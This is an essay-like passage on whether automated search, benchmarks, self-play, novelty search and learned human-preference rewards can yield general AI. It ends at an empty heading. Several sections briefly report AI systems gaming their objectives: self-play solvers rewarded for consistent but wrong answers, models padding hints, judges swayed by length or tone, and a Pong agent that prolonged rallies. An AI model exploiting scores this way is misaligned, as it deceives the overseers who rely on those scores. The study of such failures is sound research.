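In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine the validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Less than a tenth used complete real-world tasks.

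A reasonable test can mislead. Some benchmarks for "mathematical reasoning" reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so the questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model that does well on them may still fail on the same problems with larger numbers, and its benchmark score wouldn't reveal this.

Scores on hard tests have nonetheless risen quickly. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of difficult questions from many academic fields. The best model scored 8 per cent when Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in January 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, using tools. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues found a best score of 2.5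 per cent in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that are easy for people but that models still get wrong. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the best five of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in a row, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent. Misreading an image caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

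These failures are real, but two features of the exam's design make them look worse than they are. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model had failed it, so the exam shows that weak spots exist but not how common they are. It also has no human figure for getting 16 answers in a row right. On the original question in each group, individual people were right 90.8 per cent of the time, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores. A person with that accuracy who made errors at random would get 16 in a row right about one time in five.

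The kinds of mistake are more informative than the total scores. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' weakest areas. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Some of this negative correlation must come from choosing questions that models find hard, but it suggests that a question can be a good test of ability for people and a poor one for machines.

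### Would a broad enough set of tests do?

A modest sample of problems is more or less enough to test general intelligence in people, because someone who is good at one sort of problem tends to be good at others. No IQ test covers everything a person might have to think about, but Legg and Hutter point out that the standard tests all measure roughly the same thing, give stable results, and predict how well people will do at school. In 2003, Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed testing machines the same way, calling an agent intelligent if it excels at all the established tests of human intelligence.

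Legg and Hutter object that this assumes the test-taker isn't a bundle of separate programs, each written for one type of question. Nobody bothers to state that assumption about people, but a machine could be such a bundle and be nearly useless at everything else.

The best reply is that a developer can write special programs for ten kinds of puzzle, but with ten thousand kinds of task it's probably easier to build something general. Recent models fit this reply fairly well. The ones that did best on ARC-AGI-3 had not been built to play small coloured games, and models of the same generation were also proving famous theorems.

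However, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a gap that a large set of tests had missed. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. Hong gave six models, including the index's top two, real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Supporters of broad testing can answer that Hong's tasks are themselves a test, and that adding them would improve the set. Testing does improve this way, but only if somebody keeps noticing what the current tests leave out. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* goes further and argues that no static test is enough to measure general intelligence.

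Legg and Hutter compare testing for intelligence with testing for randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no significant pattern, but nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. In practice people run many statistical tests, which work well on most sequences but not on one constructed to pass them. People who take an IQ test are like the ordinary sequences, since nobody selected them for their scores. The winners of a search are more like the constructed sequence, because they survived by passing the tests.

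A fixed set of tests can therefore be good evidence of a machine's intelligence if the machine was built for other purposes, but much weaker evidence if it was selected on those tests. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some tests out of the search and replacing the ones they use. The weaker reading of premise 2 requires only that the score rise as candidates become more intelligent, and tests renewed in this way might meet that requirement for a long time.

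The ARC Prize Foundation is now planning a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. This is much closer to what Deutsch means by intelligence. The designers can already know the ideas, as long as the ideas are new to the machine, much as a child can work out for herself why there is no largest prime. The hard part will be making sure the machine has never come across the ideas before.

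## Intelligence from objectives that do not mention it

ARC and the Turing test are meant to measure intelligence, or something close to it. A search can instead score candidates on a task that is hard to do well without intelligence, such as raising offspring, guessing the next word of a text or beating an opponent. If intelligence helps candidates score well, the search may find it without anyone having to write a test for it. This is the best reply to premise 2 of Deutsch's argument, and it has happened at least once, when evolution produced human intelligence.

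### Natural selection

Natural selection favours genes whose carriers leave more descendants, and intelligence matters only when it helps with that. A bigger brain may help an animal find more food or win more allies, but it also uses more energy and takes longer to mature. This process produced people less than a billion years after nervous systems first evolved. The LessWrong commenter uses this as a counterexample to the stronger reading of premise 2.

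The example is of less use to engineers if repeating evolution would cost too much, or if our ancestors were extraordinarily lucky. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine both possibilities. They estimate the cost by counting neurons:

- The world has about 10^19 insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, that makes 10^24 neurons, and multiplying by ten allows for all other animals.
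- Simulating one neuron takes between 1 and 10^10 operations a second, depending on the detail.
- Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year multiplies the work by 10^9.

Together these give 10^34 to 10^44 operations a second. (Shulman and Bostrom print the lower figure as 10^31, a thousand times less than their inputs imply.) The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16. Computers were becoming ten times faster roughly every 6.7 years, and after a century at that pace the fastest would reach only about 10^31.

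An engineer could avoid much of this work. A great deal of natural selection went into contests between parasites and immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom think an engineer could reduce the work by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25, and they see no good way to tell which. But some of that reduction would come from rewarding intelligence directly, using a series of tests that gradually get harder. The engineer would still face Deutsch's question of where to get those tests.

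#### Why our existence is weak evidence

Suppose intelligence evolves on most planets that have life, or on only one such planet in 10^1000. In both cases, everyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Our own existence therefore seems to reveal very little about the odds, just as interviewing only lottery winners reveals little about the odds of winning.

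Philosophers disagree about this. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Every member of that group finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, so the finding doesn't favour either hypothesis. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there are about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so someone who first thought the two hypotheses equally likely should come to consider easy evolution 10^1000 times as likely as the alternative. That would settle the matter, but by the same reasoning, anyone who gives even the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should be certain that we live in one, so it would be better to have evidence that doesn't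 rely on the self-indication assumption.

Intelligence that evolved outside our own line of ancestors is some evidence that evolution can produce intelligence without extraordinary luck, because we could exist without it. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have memory and use tools. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence independently. However, all these animals inherited nervous systems from that ancestor, and nervous systems evolved only once. None of these animals has reached human-level intelligence either, so going from a crow's intelligence to a person's could still require a very unlikely step.

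Timing provides a second kind of evidence. The economist Robin Hanson imagined people who each have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error. Among those who succeed, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years take about the same time to open, because both must have opened early by luck. But the time left over at the end is typically about as long as each hard lock took, so a lot of leftover time suggests that there were few hard locks.

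Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, which had perhaps another 1.1 billion habitable years left. If intelligence required seven steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the planet's habitable life, only 21 per cent of the planets where intelligence evolved would have produced it this early. Under the same model, it is unlikely that more than one such step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

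This evidence counts against the idea that intelligence depended on a long series of lucky accidents, especially recent ones. It is much weaker evidence about the origin of life or of the first nerve cells, but an engineer doesn't have to repeat those.

### Copying a culture

Deutsch thinks the ability to guess at explanations and correct them spread among early humans because it let them inherit useful knowledge, and that selection hardly rewarded inventing anything. To learn fire-making from an elder, a child has to guess why the elder cuts a groove in a piece of wood and gathers dry kindling. A child who copied movements without understanding their purpose might reproduce the elder's cough and leave out the groove. Most first guesses are wrong, so the child also needs a way to find and correct mistakes. For Deutsch, this is the same process that creates new scientific theories.

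His evidence is that technology barely changed for hundreds of thousands of years. If people had regularly used their creativity to innovate, each invention would have made others possible and progress would have accelerated. Instead, in a typical generation nobody benefited from any progress.

This shows that lasting inventions were rare, but creativity can be useful without producing one. A hunter who works out where a wounded animal has gone, or a liar who thinks of a good excuse, benefits without leaving archaeological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom mention Betty, a crow that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. So selection may have favored improvisation as well as copying.

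If Deutsch is right, though, his account undercuts his premise. Faithful copying is easy to test. A judge could check whether the pupil's fire burns, or how closely the pupil's axe matches the elder's, without understanding creativity. On Deutsch's account, rewards for something like faithful copying produced the only creative minds we know of. He still says that developers will have to give up training programs towards a testable objective.

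He could reply that the outcome was terrible, because societies that depended on faithful copying suppressed the creativity of nearly everyone in them, and nobody knows how to prevent that in an artificial version. Like his objection to evolving ape-like AIs, this is a moral point and doesn't show that the search would fail. He could also say that selection shaped the genes, while the children's own thinking had no fixed objective. That's true, and Turing's outer search over child machines was meant to work the same way.

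One score that Deutsch's account suggests is how well a program can copy complicated human behaviour. Developers of language models have tried something very close to this.

### Predicting the next word

In pretraining, a language model reads a text from left to right and gives a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens.) The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came:

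L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of words and xᵢ is the i-th word. A word contributes 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if the model gave it 1/8.

Suppose a model has read "The shop sold 17 lamps at 3 dollars each and took in" and the next word is "51". A model that has learned only to expect a number below about 100 might give "51" a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 6.64 bits. A model that can multiply might give it 0.95, for a loss of 0.07 bits. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss on every word, so the signal is graded and plentiful.

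Memorising this sentence wouldn't help a model predict the answer for a shop that sold 19 lamps, but learning to multiply would. In other text, the next word may depend on the rules of chess, the effects of a drug or what a jealous character believes about her sister, and a model will predict better if it can work these things out. With enough varied text, learning general skills is a more efficient way to reduce the loss than learning a separate trick for each case.

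The reward for such skills is small, though. If one word in 500 requires multiplication, learning to multiply saves only about 0.013 bits per word on average. Spelling, grammar and common phrases affect far more words. A small improvement in the loss can therefore reflect either a large improvement in reasoning or slightly better prediction of punctuation.

#### How closely the loss tracks ability

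The loss also measures how well a model can compress text. Arithmetic coding can use a model's predictions to store each word in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that word, so better predictions make smaller files. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this to compare 31 language models from many developers. They measured how many bits per character each model needed for recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, chosen because the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They then compared the results with average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The correlation was about −0.95 in each area, so models that needed fewer bits almost always scored higher.

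This is strong evidence that a score can track a wide range of abilities without testing any of them. The exact relationship between the score and these abilities is less certain. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) found a logarithmic rather than linear relationship for code. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that a model with a lower loss sometimes did worse on reasoning tasks after further training.

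The training text also matters a great deal. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of pretraining data determines how the loss relates to performance on other tasks, while the size and design of the model make little difference. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, fell on a single curve of loss against ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) assumes that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, but it also cites a finding that as few as 39 per cent of individual tasks improve predictably with scale.

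A model trained only on weather reports could become very good at predicting them without learning anything about law. The fitness function therefore includes both the formula for the loss and the training text, which people wrote.

#### Does the intelligence come from the text?

A defender of Deutsch could reasonably object that 51 was in the sentence because somebody had done the sum. On this view, if the loss compares a model's output with the work of billions of intelligent people, the score already contains human intelligence, and the search has only copied it.

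Today's language models do largely depend on intelligence that already existed, because their training requires text by intelligent writers. But this doesn't show that a search for AGI must start with an AGI. People wrote the text for other reasons, and none of them judged a candidate. The program that computes the loss only looks up the probability the model gave the next word and takes a logarithm.

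Even if the objection is right, the prediction objective doesn't limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote the text, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply 83 by 97 and then write "8,051 is the product of 83 and 97". To predict "83" with confidence, a model has to factor 8,051. A chemist can read a melting point off an instrument, but a model that hasn't seen the result needs a theory to predict it. Training may not develop such abilities, however, because they would improve the prediction of very few words.

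Experiments with data that contain no human writing show that some of the benefit comes from prediction itself. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained models on moving patterns. Each pattern fills a 12-by-12 grid, and a small network with random weights sets each cell's next state from the current states of the cell and its neighbours. Every sequence follows a different rule, so the model has to infer the rule from the sequence so far to predict what comes next.

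After 164 million tokens of these patterns, the models trained on ordinary text. Their final perplexity was up to 6 per cent lower than that of models without the warm-up. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss, so this means a loss up to about 0.09 bits per token lower. The patterns even worked better as a warm-up than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar effect when data produced by simple algorithms made up as little as 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the training. With this data, models needed only 55 to 86 per cent of the original data to reach the same loss.

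Models can therefore learn something useful about finding rules by training on data that contains no human thought. The effect on reasoning was modest. The share of problems in a school mathematics set that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent, and that was after training on billions of tokens of human text. The experiments weaken the claim that all of a model's intelligence comes from the people who wrote its training text, but they don't come close to producing a capable model without that text.

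### Opponents as tests

Competition can provide a test that becomes harder as the candidates improve. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and learned to play each game better than any human by practicing only against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search improved on those suggestions by looking several moves ahead. The program then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the final results of the games.

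A program that plays against a copy of itself gets informative scores. A beginner who plays only world champions will lose every game, and a result that never varies provides no information. When the two players are equally good, each result provides about one bit of information if draws are rare. Self-play keeps the players equal at every level, from random moves to superhuman ones, so nobody has to design a series of harder tests.

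Evolutionary contests don't always work. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) list ways in which earlier ones failed. Some settled into mediocre play, and in others one side became so much better that the weaker side could learn nothing from losing. A population can also cycle through strategies, as in rock, paper, scissors, so that each new champion beats the last without any overall improvement.

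AlphaZero was not directly rewarded for sacrifices or good openings, but it discovered them because they helped it win. The rules of the game still determine who has won, though. A better understanding of history would not have helped AlphaZero win, so training did not select for it.

#### Models that set their own problems

Language models can use self-play on a wider range of tasks if one copy sets problems for another. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model to do both jobs:

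1. The model writes a short program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program to get the correct output, and the system throws away programs that fail.
3. The model then tries to work out a missing piece, such as the output, an input that would give a certain output, or the program itself.
4. Python checks the answer, and the solver gets a point if it is right.

The problem-setter's reward is 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise it is 1 minus the solver's success rate. With eight attempts, a problem solved four times earns 0.5, and one solved only once earns 0.875. As the solver improves, old problems earn less, so the setter has to find harder ones.

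This training raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for one model and 15.2 for another, although all the problems were about code. Ordinary reinforcement learning on coding problems that people had collected raised those scores by only 0.65 points on average. These results are good evidence that practice on one kind of checkable task can improve reasoning on other kinds. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage, since both models had already learned from human text in pretraining.

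Most work of this kind stays with code and mathematics because, as *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) points out, those subjects have automatic verifiers. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to long tasks that involve several applications, without tasks or demonstrations from people. Even there, someone has supplied a verification rule for each environment that determines whether the model has succeeded, much as the rules of chess determine who has won.

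#### Why the improvement stops

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that existing self-play methods for language models stop improving because the quality of the problems gets worse, although a model could in principle go on setting itself harder ones forever. Most of these methods reward the problem setter only according to how often the solver succeeds, which is a measure of difficulty. Difficulty is a poor proxy for what is worth learning, because a pointlessly convoluted program can be just as hard to follow as an instructive one.

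The problems may also lack variety. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several models to invent 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. The most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, had the equivalent of 12 distinct kinds. A collection of only 175 examples that people helped assemble had the equivalent of 20. Prompting the models with that whole collection raised the figure to 29.1.

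*Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that the choice of which problems enter training matters more than the reward. With a strict filter on the problems, training remained stable under every reward tested, including one based only on the solver's agreement with itself. Without the filter, none of them prevented collapse. When the solver was rewarded for self-agreement, giving the problem-setter the true answers could even speed up the collapse, because clean problems made it easier for the solver to settle on consistent but wrong answers.

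Two papers explain such limits with information theory. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that training without new data can draw on only a finite amount of information, and *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that a closed loop can't add information on its own. AlphaZero learned a huge amount from only the rules of chess, but this doesn't contradict either argument, because the rules already determine the best moves and self-play works them out. Running Python programs does something similar for Zhao's model, by revealing results that the model might have got wrong. A model that writes its own questions and decides which answers are right has no such check, so its mistakes can earn rewards.

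Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, tried to train models without a verifier or a judge. In their system, one model writes a question and a hint, and another answers without seeing the hint. The system then measures how much less probable that answer becomes once the second model sees the hint. If the typical probability per token falls from 1/2 to 1/4, the hint scores about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A large drop suggests that the question was hard and that the hint contained something the model was missing. The second model then trains to prefer the answers it gives with hints.

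With G-Zero, scores rose by up to 5.21 points on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and 3.74 points on a test of general instructions. But a persuasive wrong hint can also change an answer. G-Zero's mathematical guarantee assumes that answers with hints are usually better, which a judge would otherwise have to check. The system removes the explicit judge but relies on the model's existing ability to distinguish good advice from bad. It also deducts points for long hints and repeated questions, because a model could use either to raise its score without teaching anything.

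### Rewarding whatever is new

Lehman and Stanley went further and removed the definition of success from the score. They argued that scoring progress towards a goal can lead a search away from that goal, because the early steps may look nothing like the end result. To escape from a woven finger trap, for example, a person first has to push both fingers further in, because pulling them out tightens the trap.

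Their method, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. It works like this:

1. Run each candidate and describe its behaviour with a few numbers. For a robot in a maze, these could be the coordinates of the place where it stops.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries.
3. Score the candidate by its average distance from them, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the i-th most similar behaviour.
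4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is high enough, then breed the next candidates from the highest scorers.

In the maze experiment, the distance was the square of the ordinary distance between stopping places. With k = 2, a robot that stopped 1 unit from each of its two nearest predecessors would score 1. A robot that stopped 3 units from one and 4 units from the other would score (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5.

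Lehman and Stanley compared three ways to search for a small neural network that could steer a robot through a maze: novelty search, a search that rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal, and a search that gave every robot a random score. All three used the same evolutionary algorithm and tested up to 250,000 robots per run. The robots could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The mazes had dead ends that came close to the goal, so a robot had to move away from the goal before it could reach it.

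| Maze | Rewarding closeness | Rewarding novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Solved in 40 of 40 runs, after 56,334 robots on average | Solved in 40 of 40 runs, after 18,274 robots on average | Solved in 21 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40, after 35,109 robots on average | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tried |

In the hard maze, selecting robots for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting them at random. Robots got stuck in dead ends, where every small change took them further from the goal and lowered their score. Novelty search stopped rewarding the dead ends once enough robots had been there, so robots had to go somewhere else to score well. It also did better at evolving two-legged robots that could walk. The first ones fell over, but after the search had found several ways of falling, a robot had to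 stay up for longer to do anything new.

The last row of the table shows the method's main weakness. With two walls missing, a robot could leave the maze and find endless new places to stop without learning to steer around anything. The walls had made novelty useful by limiting the number of different places a robot could stop.

Novelty search also depends on someone choosing which differences count. Each robot's final coordinates were a very good choice for a maze. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its distance from the goal alone, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because a robot in a dead end could get the same description as one on the far side of the maze. They had to know that location mattered, even though they didn't need to know the route. Nobody has an equally good list of what to record for a search over minds.

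The experiment bears directly on Deutsch's claim that being able to recognise an AGI won't help anyone build one. Lehman and Stanley's program checked whether each robot had reached the goal. That pass-or-fail result would have been useless for guiding the search, but the program used it only to decide when to stop. Someone who could recognise an AGI could also use that ability to decide when to stop a search, provided that some other score led the search to one. But the space of possible programs looks much more like the maze without its outer walls, so novelty alone would probably not be enough to find an AGI.

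### The return of the judge

Kenneth Stanley has since generalized this result into an argument against objectives. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) describes his view that achieving ambitious goals depends on stepping stones that nobody can identify in advance. YouTube, for example, began as a video dating site. Stanley recommends an open-ended search that follows whatever is interesting, with no final goal.

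"Interesting" has to mean more than "new", because a television showing static never repeats itself. Budd and Scarfe cite a 2024 definition by a team under Tim Rocktäschel at Google DeepMind. Under this definition, an open-ended system produces things that an observer finds increasingly hard to predict, but that become more predictable to an observer who has studied more of the earlier ones. Static doesn't qualify because studying it doesn't help anyone predict what comes next. A growing branch of mathematics could qualify, since each new result may be surprising and still make more sense to someone who knows the earlier results.

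This definition includes an observer, and what counts as interesting depends on how much that observer can learn. A child and a physicist would judge the same lecture differently. So whoever runs the search has to choose an observer, and that choice takes over much of the fitness function's role in determining what gets selected.

In Woolley and Stanley's version of the maze task, a user looked at the robots' behaviours on a screen and selected the interesting ones, while novelty search produced more. The user's role is close to that of Turing's experimenter, and it has the same drawback, that people are slow. More recent systems, beginning with OMNI, use a language model to judge what is interesting instead. A language model has been trained on a vast amount of text about what people find interesting, and it can make millions of these judgements.

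The search therefore relies on a judge again, but the judge has an easier job than the one Deutsch described. It only has to pick out oddities that might be worth pursuing, not decide whether a candidate is generally intelligent or even better than the last one. Missing some oddities may do little harm, as long as the search keeps plenty of others.

Consistent mistakes are more dangerous, because the search will exploit them. Yu and colleagues gave nine AI judges pairs of answers in which length, formatting or a confident tone could hide the difference in quality. The judges preferred the better answer only 36 to 54 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would. Giving them a rubric, a written list of marking criteria, raised this to 64 to 84 per cent. An open-ended search, though, would need a rubric for discoveries that nobody has made yet.

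A language model's ratings of what is interesting also derive from what people have already found interesting. They should work well for ideas that resemble past successes, but Stanley argues that the important stepping stones often don't, and the model would tend to reject those. One remedy is to keep some candidates that the model rates as uninteresting, although more of the search would then go to random noise.

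## Learning the fitness function from people

Premise 1 of Deutsch's argument is that an automatic search has to score its candidates automatically, and people are far too slow to score millions of them. But a person can judge a small sample, and a model trained to predict that person's judgements can score the rest, so nobody has to write down what makes a candidate good. In an older and simpler version of this method, a person does all the judging.

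### Breeding by eye

In 1986 the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a program that draws branching figures from a few numbers, which act as genes for traits such as branch angle. The program shows mutated versions of a figure, the user picks one to breed from, and the cycle repeats. Dawkins called the figures biomorphs, and after enough rounds they can look like insects.

In *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, Sims (1991) bred colour images in the same way. Each image comes from a formula that turns a point's coordinates into a colour. A mutation might replace an absolute value with a cosine, or copy one part of the formula into another. The computer displays 20 to 40 images, the user chooses one or two, and the program breeds the next batch from them. The user doesn't need to know anything about the formulas. Sims left the scoring to a person because a program can't easily measure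 how good an image looks.

In interactive evolution, a person's judgments serve as the fitness function. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2002) surveyed about 250 papers on the method, and some of them used a person for reasons other than taste. Only the wearer can tell how a hearing aid sounds, for example. In one system the wearer rated sounds while an evolutionary algorithm adjusted the settings, and wearers preferred the results to those of a conventional fitting method.

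People get tired, which Takagi says limits a search to about 10 or 20 generations in practice. The batches also have to be small, because only so many images fit on a screen, and a listener has to remember each sound while hearing the next. Choosing one image out of 20 provides at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, so 20 generations provide at most about 86 bits, which is too few to specify even the hidden string of 100 bits.

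Picbreeder, a website from 2008, eased this problem by letting visitors continue breeding pictures that other people had started. A line of pictures could then run for many more generations than one person would put up with, but somebody still had to look at every batch.

Other researchers tried to predict the user's scores. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues did this for the design of a tiny vibrating part in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2006), and one of their predictors consisted of four simple rules. In *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation* (Suga, Ogata and Sugano, 2008), users rated a few representative candidates and the program estimated the fitness of the others, so the population could grow without more work for the user.

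Takagi, one of Kamalian's co-authors, had doubted in his survey that anyone could build a complete model of something as individual as taste, and he saw this as a reason to put the person in the loop. But a search doesn't need a perfect judge, so even an incomplete model of taste could be useful.

### Turning choices into scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that a model of human judgement could train neural networks on fairly complicated tasks. They asked people to compare two video clips instead of scoring one, because people were much more consistent when they compared. The method works like this:

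1. The system in training tries things, at first at random.
2. A program picks pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person.
3. The person says which clip is better, or that they are equally good, or that it's impossible to tell.
4. A neural network called the reward model learns to give rewards that fit all the choices so far.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly.
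6. The new behaviour provides new clips, and the cycle returns to step 2.

In practice, these steps happen at the same time. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the data and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. This was a rough way to avoid questions with obvious answers, and on some tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random.

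Step 4 has to turn choices into numbers, and for this they used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards that the model gives to clips A and B, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If they are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If A scores 1 more than B, it is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73 per cent. A difference of 2 gives 88 per cent, and 3 gives 95 per cent. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

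The loss for each comparison is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose the model scores A one point higher than B. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a push 2.7 times as strong. When people pick A 73 times out of 100, the 73 weak pushes and the 27 strong ones cancel, so the gap stays at one point.

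Either/or choices thus become graded scores, although nobody rated the clips numerically. The scores can also be used for comparisons that nobody has made. If people prefer clip A to clip B 73 per cent of the time, and B to C equally often, then A scores 2 more than C, and the formula predicts that people will prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time.

This assumes that a single scale can represent people's preferences, which is false if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. People also sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one choice in ten was random. That assumption lowers the 73 per cent to 71 and limits the model's confidence in any prediction to 95 per cent.

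### The backflip

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. It began with random movements, and after an evaluator had made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, it could flip, land upright and do it again. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot built up about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. Even if every clip lasted two seconds, the evaluator saw only one hour of it, and the reward model scored the rest.

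A reward for the backflip can be written by hand, although people often describe the task as one for which nobody could write a reward, and Christiano and colleagues called it unclear how to write one. OpenAI's announcement includes a reward that the researchers wrote in two hours. It is a few lines of code that multiply the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends partly on height, and the robot trained on it did flip. Making the 900 comparisons took about half as long as writing this reward, and the researchers judged the resulting flip much more elegant. They had also made the comparisons themselves, so it isn't surprising that the robot flipped the way they liked.

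A stricter test used tasks that already had a reward, which the researchers hid from the learner and used to measure the results. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons came close to training on the real reward. The researchers also replaced the person with a program that always preferred the clip with more real reward. With 1,400 of the program's choices, the learner did slightly better than one trained directly on that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

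Results on seven Atari video games were mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback beat the standard training method, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car, while the game gives points only for overtaking. In Q*bert, the system trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. Each task had only one run with human feedback, so any single result could be luck, but together the results are good evidence that a model of people's choices can often replace a written reward.

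The researchers had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them only at the start, one system learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, so its rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had learned only from the system's clumsy early play, which didn't show everything that matters in a good game.

Christiano and colleagues say their basic approach wasn't new, and that their contribution was to make it work at a much larger scale. They estimate that a reward model cuts the human judgement needed by a factor of about 1,000. For the Atari games, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 spent on computing.

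With the same saving, one judge could hold 1,000 five-minute Turing tests in place of a million, which would take about 83 hours instead of nine years. If verdicts on the 1,000 predict verdicts on the rest, Premise 1 is a much smaller obstacle than it looked in 2012. Predicting verdicts with less of the judge's time doesn't answer Deutsch's separate objection that they would reward the wrong thing.

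### From clips to answers

In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human comparisons to train a large language model to follow instructions. People compared written answers instead of video clips, but the reward model and the reinforcement learning played the same roles. The method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, soon became a standard stage in training chatbots.

A reward model needs many comparisons, though, and it can learn that people tend to prefer long or neatly formatted answers. It also gives a single number without reasons. Developers have therefore turned to AI judges. A language model can judge answers without any training on people's choices, because it has already been trained on a huge amount of text in which people praise, criticise and correct each other's work.

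The simplest approach is to ask the judge for a mark out of ten. Many developers now give it a rubric as well. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey, traces rubrics to educational testing, where they turn a teacher's unspoken sense of quality into criteria that somebody else can apply. With a rubric, an AI judge can answer narrow questions, such as whether a response mentions a certain risk, and the developer can read and change the criteria.

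### Marking against a rubric

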